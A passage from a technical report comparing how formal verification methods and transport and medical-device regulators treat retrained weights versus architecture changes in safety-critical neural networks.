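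In differential verification, the engineer tries to prove that the new network f′ gives outputs close to those of the old network f, meaning that |f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x in a region, where ε is a small tolerance.

Bounding the old and new networks separately gives a loose estimate of how much an update changes the output. Suppose the first weight in the alarm network drops from 2 to 1.9. For readings from 1 to 2, the old output lies between 3 and 9 and the new one between 2.7 and 8.4. From these ranges alone, the change could be anything from −6.3 to 5.4. Following the difference through the network gives a much tighter range. The hidden unit's total falls by 0.1x, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, and multiplying by 3 gives a fall in the output of between 0.3 and 0.6. The old output was at least 3, so the new one is at least 2.4 and the alarm still sounds. Unlike IVAN, this method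 carries the old conclusion over to the new network, provided the old proof had enough margin.

Paulsen and colleagues' tool, ReluDiff, does this layer by layer. For each connection, it adds two terms: the difference carried over from the previous layer times the new weight, and the old value times the change in the weight. Both versions must have the same architecture in every layer, because ReluDiff pairs each unit with its counterpart in the other version.

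Paulsen and colleagues first tried to prove that two identical networks give the same output. One existing verifier couldn't do it however long it ran, and another timed out after several hours. Their own verifier, ReluDiff, took less than a second. They then compared networks with copies whose weights they had cut from 32 bits to 16. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while the better of the two older tools proved 413. On the largest network, ReluDiff proved all 100 properties in which three pixels of an image could take any value, but only 22 of the 100 in which all 784 pixels could vary slightly.

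*NeuroDiff* (2020) tightens these bounds with finer approximations. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes DiffRNN, which extends the approach to recurrent networks (networks that process sequences). DiffRNN too needs two versions of the network with similar structures.

An engineer can join two networks into one that computes f′ − f, then use an ordinary verifier to bound its output. In principle, this works even if the architectures differ, as long as both networks have the same inputs and outputs. However, Paulsen and colleagues found that the older verifiers performed poorly on such joined networks, even when the two halves were identical.

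### Certifying a range of weights before the update

The methods so far apply only once the new version exists, but engineers can also prove in advance that a whole range of weights is safe. Ugare and colleagues derive a simple limit for changes to the last layer, roughly the margin of the old proof divided by the size of the largest values entering that layer. In the alarm network, the lowest output for readings from 1 to 2 is 3, which leaves a margin of 1, and h is at most 3. The outgoing weight can therefore move by up to 1/3 without invalidating the proof. This limit is stricter than necessary, since the weight could safely fall almost to 2.

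*Provably Safe Model Updates* covers changes to any layer. In its method, developers look for a connected region around the old weights in which every set of weights meets a chosen standard, such as at most 10% errors on the original task. An update is safe if the new weights fall inside the region, whatever data or training method produced them. The simplest region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight.

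Suppose the box for the alarm network lets the first weight vary from 1.9 to 2.1 and fixes the other two. At x = 1, the hidden unit's total lies between 1.9 − 1 = 0.9 and 2.1 − 1 = 1.1. Multiplying by 3 gives an output between 2.7 and 3.3, so the alarm still sounds for every weight in the box. If training produces the faulty weight of 0.4 from earlier, the developer replaces it with the nearest permitted value, 1.9.

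The range of possible outputs widens when more weights can change. If the bias and the outgoing weight can also change by up to 0.1, the output at x = 1 lies between 0.8 × 2.9 = 2.32 and 1.2 × 3.1 = 3.72. The bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider, and the weights in the early layers of a deep network may be allowed almost no change.

A large box may be of little use if it is wide only for weights that don't help with the new task. In one experiment with handwritten digits, a network confined to an ordinary box averaged 20% accuracy on its second task. The average rose to 73% when the researchers used a sample of the second task's data to decide which weights the box should leave free.

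The guarantee covers average performance on data like the evaluation set, not performance on every possible input, and it needs a correction for the size of that set. With 10,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the correction is √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. To guarantee at most 10% errors, engineers would have to show that no model in the box gets more than about 8.8% of the examples wrong. The engineers also need examples that played no part in choosing the box, or the correction will be too small.

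The researchers certified a whole network only for a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. Training it on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. With ResNet-18, they updated and certified only the final classifier. For language, they likewise trained and certified a single layer, which recognised hate speech from the outputs of frozen models made by OpenAI and others. They then updated that layer on five other data sets and could often still guarantee substantial accuracy on the original one.

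### Carrying a proof over to the six-parameter network

The limit of 1.9 to 2.1 doesn't apply directly to the version of the alarm network with a duplicated hidden unit. That version has six parameters (2, −1, 2, −1, 1.5 and 1.5), while θ and u have three each. No choice of u can give θ six parameters, so the certificate doesn't cover the new version, even if it is safe.

A proof of equal outputs solves part of this problem. The earlier algebra shows that the duplicated network has the same output as the original for every x, so anything engineers have proved about the old network's outputs also holds for the new one, including that the alarm sounds for every reading from 1 to 2. The old proof only needs a margin larger than any rounding difference, and its margin here is 1.

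The box needs a separate check before it can be applied to the duplicated network, because two networks with equal outputs can differ after an update. If the update gives both copies the same first weight w, the duplicated network still matches the original network with weight w, and the old limit applies. If the copies change separately, the engineer needs a new calculation. At x = 1, each copy computes a value between 0.9 and 1.1 and contributes between 1.35 and 1.65 to the output, so the output again lies between 2.7 and 3.3. This is the same range as before, but the proof for three parameters didn't cover copies that change separately.

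### Declaring where decisions may change

Setting limits on behaviour avoids the need to match parameters. Usama and Qadir propose that developers declare a change envelope before training, which is a set of inputs on which the model's decisions may change. Developers publish a hash of the definition so that nobody can redraw the envelope afterwards. Engineers then run the original and updated models on the same inputs, which need no labels, and measure the leakage, the share of inputs outside the envelope on which the models' decisions differ. They certify the update if the evidence shows that leakage is below a tolerance, such as 5%. The method limits the chance of certifying an update whose leakage exceeds the tolerance.

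Suppose the alarm's readings are spread evenly from 0 to 5, and the developer declares that decisions may change only for readings between 0.8 and 0.9. Changing the first weight to 1.9 moves the point at which the alarm sounds from 0.83 to 0.88, so the leakage is zero. Changing it to 0.4 instead moves that point to 4.17, and the decision changes for two thirds of the readings outside the envelope. Duplicating the hidden unit changes no decisions. These calculations don't depend on which parameters the two versions share, so the method should work equally well for an architecture change, though Usama and Qadir tested only weight updates.

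A limit on all changed decisions would be simpler, but it would rule out updates meant to change some decisions. The news-filing update described earlier applied to 8.9% of the test questions and changed 23.7% of Qwen's decisions on those questions, so it would have changed 2.1% of all decisions even with no leakage. The certificate also has to state the envelope's size, because an envelope that includes every input always has zero leakage.

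Because the method needs only the models' decisions, it can handle far larger models than formal verification can. In Usama and Qadir's main experiments, no ordinary LoRA update met a 5% limit. With anchoring, their technique for keeping the new model close to the old one, all four updates to a 72-billion-parameter model met the limit after 375 to 1,200 questions. They also reran 13 anchored updates of various types and sizes, and 12 passed when tested on held-out questions.

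However, this evidence is statistical and covers only inputs like those sampled, and an average can hide a concentrated change. One anchored update that altered facts had only 5.3% leakage overall but changed about 90% of the answers to a group of closely related questions. Usama and Qadir recommend certifying important groups separately. Leakage can also accumulate. In theory, 20 updates with up to 5% leakage each could change every decision, though in practice it may grow more slowly. After four consecutive anchored updates, Qwen's decisions outside all four envelopes had changed on 4.3% of questions, compared with a certified limit of 12.0%.

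### How far this justifies treating the changes differently

The methods that depend on an unchanged architecture are also the ones that researchers have tried only on small networks or small parts of large ones.

| Method | Where it needs the same architecture | Largest model in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| IVAN, with splits on hidden units | When it loads the old tree | 9,508 units |
| ReluDiff | From the first layer, to pair the units | 4,096 hidden units |
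| Certified box of weights | When it adds u to θ | A small digit classifier, or the final classifier of a larger model |
| Declared change envelope | Nowhere | 72 billion parameters |

The certified box gives engineers a good technical reason to treat some weight updates differently. If they have proved that every model in the box has a certain property, they don't have to test for that property again after an update that stays inside the box. A new architecture needs its own box or a proof that links it to the old architecture.

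But this reason doesn't apply to all weight updates. Fine-tuning can take a model out of the box, and retraining from random starting weights almost certainly will. A function-preserving architecture change, however, leaves every proof about the outputs valid. An approval rule based on this asymmetry should therefore depend on whether the new version is inside a certified set or has been proved to give the same outputs as the old one, rather than on whether the change is a weight update.

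Faster verification is a weaker reason for a separate approval route, because engineers can always verify a new architecture from scratch. On the harder ACAS Xu properties, IVAN cut the total verification time from 305 seconds to 32 after the weights were rounded to 16 bits. Verifying from scratch would take about four and a half minutes longer, which hardly justifies a separate route. The speedup would matter more for a network that takes weeks to verify.

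Proofs also cover only properties that engineers can write down. ACAS Xu suits proofs because each network has just five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and chooses between five pieces of advice. An engineer can state a rule such as "never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is close and straight ahead". Image recognition has no such rules, so proofs about image classifiers usually concern small changes to particular pictures.

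A correct proof can still leave out behaviour that matters. The alarm's box guarantees that it sounds for readings from 1 to 2, but it also permits a first weight of 1.9, which silences the alarm for readings between 0.83 and 0.88. Similarly, a certified error rate doesn't cover confidence calibration or the values a monitor reads. For a stop sign detector, an assessor could accept a certified box instead of repeat tests of the property it covers, but the developer would still have to test everything else the update might have changed.

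## Deciding how to classify the change in aviation, rail and road vehicles

Before a changed system goes back into use, its maker has to determine which approval route the change requires. Rule-makers in transport have long dealt with software whose behaviour depends partly on numbers stored outside the program, and several of their safety standards let engineers verify those numbers separately from the code. If a learned system's architecture is like code and its weights are like those numbers, retrained weights might also qualify for separate verification.

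### How older standards separate code from data

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, defines a "parameter data item" as a set of values that influences the software's behavior without altering the executable code. Databases and configuration tables are typical examples. A parameter data item has the same safety level as the software that uses it, so engineers can't lower the requirements by moving something from the code into a file.

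Suppose a program warns pilots when fuel runs low. The threshold differs between aircraft types, so the program reads it from a file, and the permitted values run from 200 to 600 kilograms. DO-178C lets engineers verify the file separately from the code if four conditions hold:

1. They have developed and tested the code to handle every file that follows the rules, here any threshold from 200 to 600.
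2. The code copes with files that break the rules. A threshold of −50 must not silence the warning.
3. They can verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents.
4. Their records let them manage the file separately from the code.

If the threshold for one aircraft type changes from 300 to 350, the engineers check that the file has the right structure and that 350 is correct and consistent with the other values, but they don't have to test the code again. If any of the four conditions fails, they have to verify the code and the file together.

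Railway signalling depends on a similar separation. An interlocking is a system that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes for two trains. Every station has its own track layout, so suppliers write one generic program and describe each station in application data. An error in a station's table of conflicting routes could cause a collision even if the generic program were perfect. EN 50128, the European standard for signalling software, has a separate process for application data, in which the data have their own requirements, checks and tests. EN 50716, which replaced it in 2023, also has a separate process for these data.

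Part 6 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, distinguishes configuration data from calibration data. Configuration data control the software build, for instance by leaving out a function that one model of car lacks. Calibration data are values that engineers apply after the build, such as an engine's idle speed. By definition, they contain no executable or interpretable code. Engineers must specify the purpose, range and units of these values, and any known dependencies between them.

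### Whether weights qualify as data

Weights resemble calibration data in that they are numbers, usually in a file of their own, which a general program reads, multiplies and adds. That program can often meet the first two conditions in DO-178C. Suppose it stores weights and inputs as 8-bit integers, and each unit has 1,000 inputs. No product can exceed 128 × 128 = 16,384, so no total can exceed about 16.4 million. A 32-bit integer can hold about 2.1 billion, so the sum can't overflow, whatever weights the file contains. The program can also reject files with the wrong number of weights. Engineers could establish all this once and reuse the results after every retraining.

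The third condition is much harder to meet. An engineer can tell without running the program that raising the fuel threshold from 300 to 350 kilograms makes the warning come 50 kilograms earlier, but no engineer can predict the effect of changing one weight in a network that recognises runways. A single weight also has no correct value to check it against. The alarm network from earlier sections, for example, gave identical outputs with two quite different sets of parameters.

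Giving every weight its own permitted range doesn't solve this, because changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The alarm network computes h = max(0, 2x − 1) and y = 3h, and should sound the alarm (y above 2) at x = 1. Lowering any one of the three parameters by 0.3 leaves y at 2.1 or more. Lowering all three by 0.3 gives y = (1.7 − 1.3) × 2.7 = 1.08, and the alarm doesn't sound. Under ISO 26262, the engineer would document such dependencies between values, which is feasible for a few engine settings. In a large network, however, the safe value of nearly every weight depends on the others.

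The number of values is only part of what makes a weight change hard to review. Researchers developed the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Correcting one table entry changes the advice only for situations close to that entry, so a reviewer knows where to look, whereas changing one weight in a network can alter the advice for any situation.

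Some very small networks meet the third condition. If the first weight of the alarm network is w and the other two parameters stay fixed, the alarm sounds for any x above 5/(3w). This formula describes the network's full behaviour for every positive w, so an engineer could verify a new value of w by itself. The certified box described earlier does something similar for a small digit classifier, but only for its average error rate. None of the proof methods covered so far establishes all the behaviour of a network that recognises runways or pedestrians, even for a narrow range of weights. Under DO-178C's rule, engineers would therefore have to verify such a network's weights and code together. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) explain in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that in machine learning "data and code drive the function instead of code only".

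Comparing architecture with code has problems too. In many products, a general program reads a file listing the layers and connections and carries out the operations, so a new architecture is delivered as a data file. In other products, a converter compiles the architecture and weights into a single executable, so retraining changes the code. ISO 26262 helps somewhat with the first case, since a list of operations for a program to carry out is arguably interpretable code, whatever kind of file it is in. But if the classification depended only on whether the executable had changed, a developer could alter it by packaging the same network differently.

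The older standards do support the narrower principle that a new value needs less work if engineers have already verified the range it falls in. European aviation rules include an exception of this kind.

### Major and minor changes to aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. Point 21.A.91 of the EU's certification rules divides changes to a certified design into minor and major. A minor change has no "appreciable effect" on mass, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and all other changes are major. Both need approval, generally from the agency if the change is major, but an authorised design organisation can approve its own minor changes.

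Three of EASA's conditions for an appreciable effect matter most for learned systems, and none of the three is defined in terms of architecture or weights. A change is major if its developer shows compliance by a method that the agency hasn't previously accepted for that sort of change, if it requires a considerable amount of new or re-evaluated evidence, or if it affects a function whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous (the two worst categories).

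One of the agency's examples resembles a weight update. The agency lists "gains adjustments", along with functional modifications to software, among the changes that are major if they make an aircraft handle worse. A gain is a number that sets how strongly a flight control system responds. An engineer can adjust a gain without altering the structure of the control program, and the change can still be major.

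Under the agency's software guidance, the classification depends more on what the engineers changed. DO-178C assigns software a level according to how severe the effects of its failure could be, with Level A for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous and C for major. A change to the executable code of Level A or B software is normally classified as major, unless it involves "only a variation of a parameter value within a range already verified".

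In one hypothetical case, a network finds the runway in camera images and helps to guide the landing. Its failure would be hazardous, so the software is Level B. The developers retrain it with more night images and keep the architecture. If the converter has built the weights into the executable, the change is major unless all the new weights lie within a verified range, and for a network of this kind they almost certainly don't. If the weights are in a separate file, the change is also major because it affects a function whose failure is hazardous, even though the executable code is arguably the same as before. Replacing the network with a larger one of a different design would be major for the same reason.

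An architecture change and a weight update are more likely to be classified differently at Level C. There, the software guidance calls for a major classification only if the code is "deeply changed", and the agency's example is re-engineering that accompanies a change of processor. A new kind of network running on a new processor would probably meet that test, but retraining the old network probably wouldn't. Retraining could still be major under the general conditions if it needs a method of showing compliance that the agency hasn't accepted before. Early applicants may need such a method, because few have yet certified a retrained network.

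Read literally, the software guidance also classifies some harmless changes as major, because a function-preserving change to a Level B network, such as duplicating a hidden unit, could alter the executable. The applicant can ask the agency to reclassify a change for good reason, and a proof of equal outputs plus new timing measurements would seem to qualify. Overall, classification depends on the effect of the change, but critical software also faces a stricter test based on what the developer altered.

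### EASA's guidance on machine learning

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, dated March 2024, the agency sets out objectives that it expects developers to meet. The paper isn't binding, but applicants can use it until formal rules exist. One objective is to describe the model's architecture. Another covers requirements for the learning process, including the loss function, the starting weights and the training settings.

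EASA considers four kinds of change to models that an authority has already approved. A change of installation moves the model to a new setting, such as another airport. A change of application gives it a new function, such as requiring an aircraft detector to detect drones too. The other two are a new development environment, such as a newer version of the training software, and a new inference platform, meaning the hardware and software that run the finished model. EASA does not treat retraining or a new architecture as a separate category.

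For each kind of change, the paper shows which objectives the developer must meet again and which can rely on work already done. Roughly, it comes to this:

| Change | Data collection and checks | Architecture and learning requirements | Training and testing of the model | Conversion and tests on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Again | Reuse | Again | Mostly again |
| Application | Again | Again | Again | Again |
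| Development environment | Mostly reuse | Again | Again | Again |
| Inference platform | Mostly reuse | Reuse | Reuse | Again |

The change in the installation row resembles a retraining. If the landing system has to work at a new airport, the developers collect and check new images, then train and test the model. They can reuse earlier work for only three of the sixteen learning objectives: the architecture description, the learning requirements and the qualification of the training tools. If they also changed the loss function or the training settings, they would have to revise the learning requirements, even if the architecture stayed the same.

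A redesign that uses the old training data looks more like the row for a new development environment, where all the learning objectives apply again but most of the work on data remains valid. Retraining on new images and redesigning the model therefore each reopen some work that the other doesn't. This is an inference from the neighbouring categories, since the agency has no row for either case. It suggests that the paperwork for a weight update may not be a subset of the paperwork for an architecture change.

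The agency explicitly addresses transfer learning, in which developers often freeze a model's early layers. All the objectives for describing, training and testing the model apply, as do nearly all those for data. Developers get little credit for freezing layers, except for some of the work on explaining how the model reaches its outputs. This is stricter than the transfer assurance proposed by Picardi and colleagues, who hoped to avoid repeating work on the frozen parts.

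The agency classifies optimisations made after training by their effect on behaviour. During implementation, developers may choose a different number format or a faster way of computing convolutions without returning to the learning stage, provided that the model's behaviour and performance stay within stated tolerances. A converter may also remove parts of the structure needed only for training, if the developer confirms that behaviour hasn't changed. An optimisation that affects behaviour or performance, as pruning or quantisation may, goes back to the learning stage for assessment.

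In an annex to the concept paper, the agency says that AI might require new guidance on telling major changes from minor ones under the older rule, point 21.A.91. It also lists the rule that defines the type design, because someone has to decide which AI-related data belong to the approved design. If the training set belonged to it, replacing the training set would change the approved design, even before anyone trained a new model.

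EASA began formal rulemaking in November 2025 with a proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The agency intends the proposal as the basis of a framework that other parts of aviation could adopt later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes a two-stage plan, with a second proposal due in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released for comment a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). In September, the agency was still working on the rules for particular areas, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

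In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". The agency is therefore unlikely to start treating retraining as a routine change of parameters. It also said that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, as well as to cyber threats and data quality, but did not distinguish between kinds of update.

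### The unfinished aviation standard

Aircraft makers also need a technical standard that shows how to meet such objectives. A joint committee of EUROCAE, which writes standards for European aviation, and SAE, a US engineering association, has been working on one since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft for comment in August 2025, with a deadline in mid-September. In slides for a meeting at the US Federal Aviation Administration that same month, the committee gave June 2026 as its target for publication (SAE and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists June 2027 as the committee's target for a document of supporting information.

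The first edition will concentrate on supervised learning done before the system enters service, so it won't cover a model that keeps learning in flight. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) describes two linked sequences of work in the draft. In the first, developers write requirements, manage the data, design the model, and validate and verify it. In the second, they implement the model on its target platform and verify it again there. The draft is designed to work with DO-178C, which would still govern the software that runs the model.

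De Cacqueray and colleagues at Airbus apply the process to a hypothetical network that spots F-15 and F-16 fighters approaching a tanker aircraft to refuel. One requirement is that the images in most of the data sets be split equally among four lighting conditions. If the network did badly on cloudy mornings, developers could add cloudy-morning images and retrain it. That would upset the balance, so they would have to return to the data stage and either add other images or justify a new requirement. If they instead kept the images and replaced the network with another design, they could start again at the model design stage. Both the retrained network and the replacement would then go through the remaining verification and implementation steps.

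Retraining the network to recognise a third type of aircraft would affect earlier stages of development than either of these changes. The developers would have to change the requirement that names the F-15 and F-16, as well as the data requirements, which fix the share of images that show each aircraft. In this case, the amount of work they had to repeat would depend more on the intended use than on whether they changed the weights or the architecture.

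### Software updates to road vehicles

Under type approval, which applies to cars in Europe, Japan and other places that use UN vehicle regulations, an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers the manufacturer's later changes to the software. It defines software as digital data and instructions, and it counts changes to configuration parameters as software updates. New weights and new architectures are therefore both updates, however the manufacturer packages them.

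The manufacturer must have a software update management system, which an authority audits. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether the update affects any type-approved system, whether it adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or disabled at approval, and whether it affects any other system that the vehicle needs for safe operation. If the update affects characteristics that the approval covers, the manufacturer must contact the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. The software has a separate identification number for each regulation it helps the vehicle meet, and the manufacturer must change this number when an update leads to an extension or a new approval.

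The route depends on how a change affects approved functions, and none of these questions refers to architecture or weights. For example, automatic emergency braking has its own UN regulation and performance tests. Retraining the network that detects pedestrians for it, or replacing that network with a new kind, could change how early the car brakes, so the manufacturer has to work out whether the approval still holds. Retraining or redesigning a network that recognises spoken requests for music would not affect any approved system, so neither change should need an extension.

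The weak point is that the manufacturer makes the first assessment. A manufacturer that classifies retraining as routine maintenance may not test it thoroughly enough to discover an effect on braking. Re-evaluating the assurance argument under ISO/PAS 8800, as described earlier, could provide some of the missing evidence. The UN has been drafting a general regulation on automated driving systems, which its working party planned to put to a vote in June 2026. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, physical tests and monitoring in service. Retraining or redesigning a driving system could invalidate parts of that safety case.

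Tesla made a large architecture change to cars already on the road with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which reached customers in early 2024. According to the release notes, a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of explicit C++ code for driving on city streets. The human driver remained responsible for supervising the car. In the United States, Tesla did not need a regulator's approval before releasing the update, although the national road safety agency can investigate defects and seek a recall afterwards.

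This change also affects how one would classify later updates. An engineer who wanted the car to leave more room around cyclists might edit a line of code if the driving rules were hand-written, but would make the same change to an end-to-end network by retraining it, which produces new weights. An approval rule that required closer scrutiny of code than of data would therefore have subjected changes in driving behaviour to less scrutiny just as that behaviour became harder to inspect. Regulation 156 avoids this problem because it covers both data and instructions.

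### Significant changes on the railway

European railways use a separate test of significance for technical, operational and organisational changes. Under the EU's common safety method for risk assessment, Regulation 402/2013, the company proposing a change first decides whether it affects safety. If it does, and no national rule settles whether the change is significant, the company decides using expert judgement. A significant change must go through a full risk management process, which an independent body assesses. For any other change, the company documents its reasons and manages the risk through its ordinary safety procedures.

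The regulation gives six criteria for this judgement. Suppose a train has a camera and a network that warns the driver of obstacles on the track. The operator might retrain the network on winter images or replace it with a different kind of network on a new computer:

| Criterion | Retraining on winter images | New network and computer |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences of failure, in a credible worst case | Same obstacle, same collision | Same obstacle, same collision |
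| Novelty, for the industry or the company | Low if the company has done it before | Higher if either is new to it |
| Complexity of the change | Few parts change, but the effects may be hard to trace | More parts and interfaces change |
| Ability to monitor the change and intervene | Good if the old monitor still works | May require a new monitor |
| Ability to go back | Reload the old weights | May require refitting the old computer |
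| Earlier changes that were not significant | Includes previous retraining | Includes previous retraining |

The criteria don't name architecture or weights either, but novelty, complexity and reversibility tend to give an assessor good reasons to treat the new network as the more significant change. However, retraining would be novel for a company that had never retrained a safety-related network, and that company might already have years of experience with the replacement design on other trains. If the driver relies heavily on the warnings, the worst case could make both changes significant, even if the company can easily reload the old weights.

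The last criterion matters most for frequently retrained systems. Suppose the operator retrains the obstacle detector every three months and each time reasonably concludes that the change isn't significant. Small effects can still add up, as with the repeated updates described earlier. The regulation requires the operator to take into account all recent safety-related changes that it didn't judge significant, so it can't assess the eighth retraining only against the seventh. To judge the combined change well, it would need to keep the version that the independent body last assessed and test each new version against it.

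## Deciding whether a medical device change needs new approval

China's rules for medical software come much closer than any of the transport rules to sorting changes by whether engineers altered the architecture or the weights. American and European regulators instead consider how a change could affect patients, and the United States also lets manufacturers get some changes approved before making them. A company that sells the same scan-reading software in all these places may need permission for an update in one but not in another.

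### China's two classes of update

In 2019, China's medical device regulator published *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, a set of review points for deep-learning software that helps clinicians make decisions. The regulator treats an update as major if it affects safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, and the manufacturer must then apply for a registration change. The manufacturer can release a minor update under its own quality management system, the documented procedures it uses to control its products.

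The regulator describes two classes of update common in learned software. An algorithm-driven update changes the algorithm, its structure or workflow, the software framework it uses (such as TensorFlow), or its inputs and outputs. A data-driven update results only from an increase in training data. Algorithm-driven updates are usually major. A data-driven update is major if there is a statistically significant difference between the new version's measured performance and the results approved at the last registration.

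For a hypothetical network that finds nodules in lung scans, the rules would probably work like this:

| Change | Class | Does it need approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the old scans plus 5,000 new ones | Data-driven | If performance differs significantly |
| Retrain on new scans and discard the old ones | Algorithm-driven | Usually |
| Double the number of layers | Algorithm-driven | Usually |
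| Duplicate a hidden unit without changing any output | Algorithm-driven | Usually |
| Move the same weights to another framework | Algorithm-driven | Usually |
| Retrain on the same scans with a new random seed | Unclear | Unclear |

The second row shows that the regulator's distinction doesn't exactly match the one between architecture and weights. Retraining that discards the original data changes only the weights, but the regulator treats it like a new structure. This makes sense because the network may forget the old cases, and the earlier evidence about the training data no longer applies.

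The last row is hard to classify because the amount of data hasn't grown. Removing mislabelled scans from the training set raises the same problem. The regulator calls data-driven updates a special case of algorithm-driven ones, which suggests that any other retraining counts as algorithm-driven. If so, correcting a few hundred wrong labels could face a stricter rule than adding thousands of new scans.

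The class of update affects the need for new approval more than it affects the testing required. Both kinds of update require a performance evaluation and a clinical evaluation. Under the review points, high-risk software, such as a program that screens pathology slides, in principle needs a clinical trial if its scope of use changes substantially, but a retrospective study of existing records is enough for other changes. For lower-risk software, a retrospective study is enough in either case. A new network can therefore require new approval without requiring a clinical trial.

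A strength of the Chinese rule is that each data-driven update has to match the results approved at the last registration rather than those of the previous update, so small losses can't add up unnoticed. China's broader 2022 guideline on AI medical devices kept the two classes of update.

### How the United States came to approve changes in advance

A manufacturer can bring a device to the American market by three main routes. In a 510(k) submission, it shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices, and premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. After a 510(k), the manufacturer needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. With premarket approval, changes that affect safety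 or effectiveness generally require a supplement.

FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes made this test more specific. A change may need a submission if it introduces or alters a risk of significant harm, changes a measure that controls such a risk, or significantly affects the device's clinical functions or performance. The manufacturer has to predict a change's possible effects, whereas China's rule for data-driven updates depends on the manufacturer's measurements.

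In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA expected many changes to learned software to involve a new architecture or retraining on new data, and considered both subject to review under the 2017 guidance. A company that kept the same architecture but retrained its model every three months might therefore have had to make four submissions a year. The paper proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the agency would review together with the device.

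In December 2022, Congress gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis. A change that would otherwise need a new submission doesn't need one if it is consistent with a plan FDA has authorised. FDA's detailed advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The August 2025 edition keeps the plan's three-part structure. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that this edition covers all three routes to market and explains when a change still needs a new submission. The guidance isn't binding, and FDA staff stressed in a webinar on the 2024 text, *Final Guidance* (2025), that a plan is optional. A manufacturer can still submit each significant change separately.

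### The three parts of a plan

Suppose the maker of the nodule detector wants to retrain it every year. Its plan would need three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The maker might propose to retrain on scans from the same population and types of scanner, and to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity, the share of real nodules that the software finds. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
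2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance, such as a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of sensitivity that the maker may accept.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change might affect another, and the combined effect of all of them.

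FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. The plan must link each change to a particular test in the protocol, for example through a table. A plan "to improve the model as technology advances" would not meet this standard because nobody could determine in advance what evidence it needed.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original reveals small losses that have added up over several updates.

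A similar restriction applies to a 510(k) applicant whose predicate device has a plan. The applicant must compare its own device with the version of the predicate that existed before any changes under the plan. A modified version can become a predicate only after the agency has cleared it in a later submission. Otherwise, a competitor could rely on equivalence to a version that the agency had never examined as a finished product.

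### What the plan must include about architecture

The December 2024 text covers architecture under retraining. If retraining modifies the architecture, the manufacturer should give "the rationale or the justification for each specific architecture modification". The text's examples of such modifications are changes to training hyperparameters and to the number of nodes or layers.

Including hyperparameters makes the category wider than the usual meaning of architecture. If a developer halves the training step size and keeps every layer, the change is a weight update as this report uses the term, but the developer would have to justify it to the agency as an architecture modification.

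In practice, this may matter little, because FDA asks for the rationale for each planned change to any part of the software. An appendix to the guidance lists preprocessing, loss functions, optimisation methods and particular sets of coefficients alongside architecture and hyperparameters. A manufacturer would therefore have to justify replacing the loss function as fully as adding a layer. The guidance sets no separate performance test for a new architecture.

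Planning ahead is probably a bigger obstacle for architecture changes than justifying them. Nobody can predict the weights that next year's retraining will produce, but a manufacturer can describe the procedure precisely, including the data, settings and tests. Naming a new architecture in advance is harder, since developers often choose one after trying several or reading about a new design. A plan can cover a move from 18 layers to 50, but it is unlikely to cover a kind of network that the manufacturer hadn't considered.

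The agency's examples also fit retraining better than architecture changes. Its 2019 paper grouped architecture changes with retraining, but the equivalent passage from 2024 mentions only retraining on new data from the same population and with the same type and range of input. But the 2024 examples aren't exhaustive, and at least one manufacturer has added a new kind of network under a plan.

### Changes that fall outside a plan

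If a manufacturer's authorised plan lists a change, and the manufacturer made and tested it as the protocol required, with results that meet the criteria, it records the change in its quality system and releases the update. Otherwise, it has to assess the change under the ordinary rules, and in most cases will need a new submission.

A plan can't include changes to the device's intended use. Most changes to the indications for use, which describe the condition and patients the device is for, don't belong in a plan either, because FDA would struggle to judge their safety beforehand. Retraining can also reveal an unplanned ability. In FDA's patient-monitoring scenario, the retraining follows the protocol, but the manufacturer still needs a new submission before it can claim that its alarm predicts instability, because that claim puts the change outside the plan.

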